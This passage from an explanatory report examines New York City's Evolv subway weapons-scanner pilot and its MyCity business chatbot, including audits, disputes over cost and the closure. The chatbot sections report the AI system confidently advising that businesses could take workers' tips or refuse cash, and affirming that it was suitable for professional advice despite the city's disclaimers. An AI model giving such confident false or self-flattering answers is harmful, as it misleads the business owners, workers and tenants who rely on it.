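The Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure," partly because it found no guns. If one rider in 10,000 is armed, there is only about a one-in-four chance that a sample of 2,749 riders includes anyone with a gun, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found none. The result therefore does not show that the scanners missed a gun, though the pilot also scanned too few riders to provide much evidence that they work.

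Adams also argued that the scanners would deter people from bringing guns into the subway. If that worked, the police would find no guns, but they would also find none if nobody with a gun happened to come by or if people with guns used another entrance. To tell these explanations apart, the police would have needed to compare gun crime at stations with and without scanners, over a longer period and with many more scans. The pilot averaged about 92 scans a day across the whole system, fewer than Evolv says its scanner can handle in two minutes.

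The police also scanned too few riders to test Cahn's prediction of long lines. They said a scan took under three seconds for a person walking normally, while Offenhartz described one early rider's screening as taking 30 seconds. The police did not release how long the screenings lasted, how many officers were involved or how many riders refused. Without the staffing figures, nobody can compare the scanners with ordinary policing, which had turned up 19 guns in the subway in the first 12 weeks of 2024. The police also did not publish the race of the riders they searched, so Cahn's warning about New Yorkers of color remains untested.

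Adams also made an argument that doesn't depend on the counts. He said that statistics "don't matter if people don't believe they are in a safe environment," and a visible scanner might reassure riders even if it found nothing. A police official at the launch said that passers-by had applauded the machine, but riders who spoke to Offenhartz were less enthusiastic. These anecdotes can't replace a survey.

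### The study by S.T.O.P. and IPVM

In March 2025, S.T.O.P. published *Stand By Me*, a field study conducted with IPVM, a research firm and trade publication that covers security technology. Their staff watched Evolv scanners at work in three museums, a performing arts venue, a sports stadium and a bowling alley in New York. *Stand By Me* reports that the scanners falsely flagged one in four of the people scanned, and up to 54 percent on a rainy day. Eleni Manis, S.T.O.P.'s research director, said the machines were "better at flagging umbrellas than weapons" (S.T.O.P.).

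The rate of one in four is close to Jacobi's, which suggests that the hospital's results were not a fluke or caused by one bad setting. Both rates are several times higher than the subway's, which would make sense if bags cause much of the trouble.

The study could not confirm that every alarm was false. S.T.O.P. and IPVM concluded that none of the flagged visitors had a weapon, but they also found that guards routinely ignored alarms or made only a cursory check. The study therefore measured how often the scanners went off for any reason, though the false alarm rate is probably almost the same because very few museum visitors carry weapons.

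The guards' behavior may matter more than the rate. Cahn feared that an alarm would make officers treat an innocent rider as armed, but guards at these venues had seen so many false alarms that they stopped taking them seriously. That is a reason to doubt that the scanners protect anyone, though the guards were private and the study gives no direct evidence of how police would react. S.T.O.P. had also campaigned against Evolv for years. IPVM's part in the methods and engineering analysis only partly offsets any bias, since IPVM had also published critical research on the company before.

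### The constitutional objection

The Legal Aid Society and the NYCLU threatened to sue on the day the pilot began. They argued in the Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid & NYCLU Threaten Mayor Adams and the MTA* (2024) that scanning riders without suspicion violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

The police relied on the "special needs" doctrine, under which courts allow some searches without suspicion if the purpose goes beyond ordinary crime control. In *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted this argument for the subway bag checks because the police were looking for explosives to prevent terrorist attacks. The Supreme Court rejected drug checkpoints in Indianapolis in 2000 because their main purpose was to catch criminals.

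A search for guns falls between the two. Legal Aid used Adams's words to argue that it was the impermissible kind, since he had justified the scanners by citing random acts of violence and how safe riders felt. In its final policy, the police department said the purpose was to prevent "mass casualty events" and linked the scanners to bag checks that a court had already approved. This put the city in a better legal position than when Adams made his announcement. The two groups had said they would sue if the city deployed the scanners widely, but it never did, so the legal question remains open.

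### Evolv's access to City Hall

The city never bought the scanners for the subway. Officials said each pilot was free, and city records show no payments to Evolv, according to Simko-Bednarski, Rayman and Sommerfeldt in *DOI probing NYC Mayor Adams administration over Evolv subway weapons scanner technology*. Michael Gerber, the police department's top legal official, told the City Council in February 2025 that the pilot had ended and the scanners were "not in use at all," according to citymeetings.nyc's *Status of NYPD's electromagnetic weapons detection systems* (2025).

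Cahn was therefore wrong to speak in July 2024 of "the money we already wasted on Evolv," unless he meant the time officers spent running the machines. The price would have mattered in a larger program. Hell Gate put it at around $2,500 a month per scanner, and S.T.O.P. and IPVM found that venues were paying more than 20 times the cost of comparable metal detectors.

His suspicion about connections is better supported. Evolv's sales manager in New York, Dominick D'Orazio, was a retired police official who had served in Brooklyn South at the same time as Philip Banks, Adams's deputy mayor for public safety. Simko-Bednarski and colleagues obtained schedules showing that Banks met with Evolv at least four times in 2022. At the first meeting, on February 7, D'Orazio and other company representatives pitched the scanners for schools, hospitals and public housing. Sixteen days later, Adams announced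 a plan to put them in schools, which he eventually dropped. Banks told WIRED in May 2024 that he had never dealt with D'Orazio as a sales manager, but emails place both men at that first meeting.

Adams repeatedly invited other companies to bring their products, and some met with Banks, but none got a showcase comparable to Evolv's. As with Remark Holdings, this is evidence that Evolv had privileged access to officials and trials, but the city again signed no contract.

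A source told the Daily News that since at least August 2024, the New York City Department of Investigation had been examining how the administration vetted Evolv. Cahn responded in a statement from S.T.O.P. (2024) that the program had "stunk from the start." The department does not appear to have published any findings. As of October 2024, nobody had accused Banks or Evolv of wrongdoing in the matter.

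### The federal case against Evolv

Cahn's warning about the vendor held up best. In November 2024 the FTC voted 5 to 0 to bring a case accusing Evolv of deceiving customers, mainly schools, by claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. The complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, described the company's distinction between "weapons detection" and metal detection as mere marketing, because the scanners respond only to metal.

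Under the proposed settlement, Evolv would have to stop making unsupported claims about accuracy, speed and AI, and let certain schools cancel their contracts. The BBC reported that Evolv admitted no wrongdoing. The company had earlier blamed a misinformation campaign by people "incentivized to discredit" it. The case concerned Evolv's claims to its customers and did not examine the New York pilots, but Adams had repeated a similar promise of accuracy eight months before.

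Federal prosecutors in Manhattan also asked Evolv for documents that November without disclosing why (Offenhartz, 2024, *Federal prosecutors seek records from company that deployed AI weapons scanner*). Evolv said it was pleased to cooperate. Its business has continued to grow, with 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform*).

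## Test questions: the MyCity chatbot and the city's plan for responsible AI

On October 16, 2023, Adams released a plan for responsible AI in city government, launched a chatbot for business owners and revealed that he had been sending New Yorkers robocalls in languages he doesn't speak. The chatbot was the easiest of his administration's AI tools for outsiders to check, because anyone could type in a question and compare the answer with the law.

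The city's AI Action Plan listed 37 actions, and the city meant to start or finish 29 of them within a year, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). The city promised a framework for judging the risks of AI tools, training for its staff, guidance on buying AI and a yearly progress report.

### The mayor's robocalls

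The robocalls came up when a reporter asked why the chatbot worked only in English, although a quarter of New Yorkers aren't proficient in it. Adams replied that the city was already using AI to turn scripts into phone calls in his voice, in Mandarin, Yiddish and other languages. He said people stopped him on the street to tell him they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. Another reporter asked whether the calls disclosed that he didn't, and he said no, according to a transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office.

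Cahn responded the same day. "The Mayor is making deep fakes of himself," he said in a statement from S.T.O.P. (2023), calling the practice "deeply Orwellian" and a "creepy vanity project." He agreed that the city needed announcements in all of New Yorkers' native languages, but objected to spending public money to convince people that the mayor spoke them.

Adams argued the calls reached people the city had historically shut out. He said speakers of Bengali, Urdu and Spanish had come to city hiring events after hearing a call in their language. He said he left the ethics to "philosophical people" because he had to run the city.

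This defense justifies the translations but not the use of his voice, since another speaker could have read the same script. His story about Mandarin also suggests that the calls misled some people. But "deep fake" usually implies an imitation made without the person's consent, and Adams had approved these calls.

Cahn also objected to the plan, calling it "the height of irresponsibility" to announce one while the police used facial recognition more than 10,000 times a year, despite knowing that it put Black, Latino and Asian New Yorkers at risk of false arrest. He had a point about the plan's reach, since the measures the city highlighted would not by themselves have stopped any tool already in use. His statement didn't mention the chatbot, but he could have made a similar point about it, because the city launched it on the day it promised to develop a framework for evaluating such tools.

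### How the chatbot worked

The MyCity chatbot answered questions about starting and running a business, drawing on more than 2,000 city web pages. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, said an internal team had led the work with outside partners, and that the interface came from Microsoft and its partnership with OpenAI. The chatbot ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

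Adams said that confining the chatbot to the city's own pages would ensure that its answers were "accurate and correct." The city published little about the design, but chatbots of this kind usually start by searching the approved pages for passages related to the question. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which word comes next, then uses those passages to write an answer.

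Both steps can fail. The search may miss the page with the relevant law, or the page may be out of date, and the model may then make up a plausible answer. The model can also draw a false conclusion from a correct rule. Its sentences are equally smooth and official-sounding whether the answer is right or wrong, because it produces likely wording without checking it against the law.

The chatbot's answer about tips looks like a false conclusion from a correct rule. As Boing Boing (2024) quoted it, the chatbot cited the rules under which workers report their tips to their employer, then continued, "Therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take" a share. The reporting rules don't allow that. Limiting the chatbot to official pages could not prevent this sort of error.

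That is only a likely explanation. Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Reuters' questions about the cause of the errors, as Allen reported in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*.

### The test questions

On March 29, 2024, the news site The Markup published the first test of the chatbot, jointly with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) describes how reporters asked the chatbot questions a landlord or shop owner might ask and compared its answers with city, state and federal rules. Reuters tested the chatbot again the following week, after the mayor had promised to fix it, and found it was still wrong about cash and also wrong about the minimum wage.

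| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do landlords have to accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though some employers can count tips toward the minimum wage |
| Can a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law passed in 2020 |
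| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour in 2024 |

The Markup tested the voucher question most thoroughly. The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not have to. Discrimination based on a tenant's lawful source of income had been illegal in the city since 2008, according to Quartz.

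Answers can vary like this because language models usually choose each word somewhat randomly from several likely ones. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable on a topic, while ten wrong answers in a row are much stronger evidence that it is unreliable.

Other testers found further errors. Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, got the chatbot to say that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked. The Associated Press found that it still suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The chatbot also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it told customers.

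### How often was it wrong?

In these tests, the chatbot made serious legal errors, some of which recurred across testers, days and languages. The tests don't measure how often it was wrong overall, because journalists and housing experts chose questions on which a mistake would matter. The Markup also noted that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false advice.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published in the last days of the Adams administration, has the closest figures to an overall error rate. The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which ran the chatbot, told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate. The auditors objected that OTI had divided by the number of questions it had recorded in its review instead of the number users had asked. Using all the questions,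 they calculated weekly accuracy rates of 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025.

By that count, the chatbot failed on between one in 14 and one in 7 questions. But the figures rely on OTI's own grading. They also describe a later version, which the city had corrected in places and expanded in March 2025 to cover general city services, so they don't show how accurate the chatbot was in spring 2024. An accuracy rate also counts every failure equally. In 2025 the chatbot was often unhelpful, for example failing to answer when asked who the mayor was, but that does less damage than telling a landlord to break the law.

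User ratings are weak evidence of how satisfied people were with the chatbot. People asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, about 35 a day, but left only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Fifty of those, or 71 percent, were negative. OTI preferred to describe negative feedback as about 2 percent of all responses, which counts everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. The auditors' 71 percent may overstate dissatisfaction if annoyed users are more likely to leave ratings.

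The auditors also found that small changes in wording could determine whether the chatbot answered at all. It gave no useful answer about a summer program for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one about a program for a "5 year old kid." Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors warned that this might put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage. The finding is consistent with Cahn's argument that errors in city technology do the most harm to immigrants, among others, although the auditors did not measure how often actual users had this problem.

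### The city's defense

Adams admitted in April 2024 that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. He said new technology had to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks," and that only fearful people would run away from it. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the online map service MapQuest in its early, error-prone days, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

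OTI's spokesperson, Leslie Brown, said the chatbot had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers." She told Engadget (2024) that the site clearly marked it as a pilot and encouraged users to double-check its answers.

The city strengthened its warnings after the first story. The page had previously carried a small note about "incorrect, harmful or biased content" while describing the chatbot as trained to provide official information. The city now labeled the chatbot a beta product and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

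Adams was right that real users ask questions developers don't expect. But the minimum wage and the ban on cashless stores are among the first things anyone would check before launching a chatbot for business owners. OTI said it had tested the chatbot for flaws, yet it gave the auditors only a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which was too vague for them to tell whether the test had covered wrong or inconsistent answers.

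The disclaimers also undermined the product's purpose. The city had promoted the chatbot as a way to get trusted information about complying with the law without searching through web pages. Andrew Rigie, the head of a restaurant and bar association, had praised the new business site at its launch, but he told Reuters that if owners had to ask their lawyers whether an answer was correct, "it defeats the purpose."

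New York could have tried a less ambitious chatbot. Los Angeles also had chatbots, but its chief information officer told the Associated Press that they used closely curated content and no large language model. Such a system can answer fewer questions, but staff can check the answers before the public sees them.

### Cahn and the other critics

Cahn does not appear to have commented publicly on the chatbot's unlawful advice. The best-known criticism came from Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University. She told the Associated Press that the city was "rolling out software that is unproven without oversight" and called Adams's approach to fixing it in public "reckless and irresponsible."

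The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, focused on the supplier. In *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, its associate director, Kate Brennan (2024), told the City Council that outsourcing let companies withhold information by claiming trade secrecy. She said that when the city tried to find out what data the chatbot had been trained on, Microsoft called the information "proprietary to the vendor." She wanted city employees to build such tools instead. That might have made the chatbot easier to inspect, but it could still have made the same errors if the city used the same kind of language model.

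Stoyanovich's complaint closely resembles Cahn's general argument that officials buy technology without proof that it works. The chatbot fits that argument well because the mayor promised accuracy at the launch, but the city never produced detailed test results to support that promise. In the terms of *Move Slow and Upgrade*, better search on the city's business pages would have been an upgrade.

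Cahn's advice to judge a technology by its median outcome works less well for the chatbot. If it answered at least 85 percent of questions correctly, its median answer was correct, and it would pass. The harm came from a minority of answers that were confidently wrong about legal duties, and users could not easily tell them from the correct ones. A buyer would also need to ask how bad the failures are and whether anyone would notice them.

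### Cost and closure

Zohran Mamdani announced in late January 2026, his first month as mayor, that he would shut the chatbot down. He called it "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had seen the coverage by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible way to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken the chatbot offline by February 4.

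Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, though Shibu (2024), in *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*, put the figure at more than $600,000. The city had already spent that money, so closing the chatbot saved only its running costs, which are not publicly known. Fraser could not give a price at the launch. The whole MyCity portal, which also handles applications for childcare assistance, had cost more than $100 million by October 2025.

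### Rules for AI outside the police

No law required the city to show that the chatbot worked before launching it. The POST Act covers only the police, and the rules for other agencies mainly concerned reporting. A task force set up under de Blasio in 2018 led the city to create a post for an official in charge of algorithm policy, but the Adams administration cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to OTI. The Council also passed a law requiring agencies to report each year which algorithmic tools they have already used, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

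The AI Action Plan was supposed to fill the gap with guidance. By November 2025, OTI said it had "addressed" 35 of the 37 actions but did not make clear how many it had completed. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's technology committee, called the plan "words on a page." OTI disputed this, pointing to its expert panel, preliminary guidance and public listening sessions.

That month the Council unanimously passed three bills, together called the GUARD Act. One creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyze the tools agencies use, and the others require the office to set minimum standards for AI that affects the public and to publish a list of the systems it has assessed, according to the New York City Council (2025). Under the main bill, the office must assess a tool's risks before an agency deploys it and take complaints from the public, according to the summary in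 intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024).

An assessment before launch might have caught the chatbot's errors, depending on what the office tested. Darío Maestro, a senior legal fellow at S.T.O.P., told the Council in October 2025, the month Cahn's successor took over, that the bills didn't specify standards for using AI or criteria for audits.

In December the Council also passed a bill creating a task force on how agencies are introducing AI and what that means for civil servants. The bill became New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) after Mamdani returned it unsigned.

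The new accountability office was due by June 2026. According to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, there was still no sign of it in July, although the budget included $1.4 million for six employees. In August, the state comptroller found that the city had only partially carried out 2023 recommendations for governing AI, as McDonough (2026) reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*.

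### AI policy under Mamdani

The city still uses AI under Mamdani. His transportation department is expanding a trial of AI sensors that analyze street traffic, and city offices were already using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails when he took office. A spokesperson said the administration would use AI "only where it demonstrably improves life for New Yorkers," a standard close to Cahn's, but City Hall did not say whether it had found any other tool that failed to meet it. Mamdani's senior technology adviser, Rashida Richardson, is a civil rights lawyer who edited a 2019 AI Now report criticizing the city's use of automated decisions. Mamdani has started hiring technologists to build more of the city's tools in-house, as Brennan had urged.

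Mayor Mamdani's firmest restriction is a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI through eighth grade, which he announced on September 2, 2026, and which affects nearly 600,000 children. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), up to 50,000 high school students can join five supervised trials, and a group that includes teachers, parents and outside experts will assess the results and publish recommendations. The chatbot's pilot had no comparable plan for an outside assessment, and OTI told the city comptroller's auditors in 2025 that it did not intend to move the chatbot out of beta testing.
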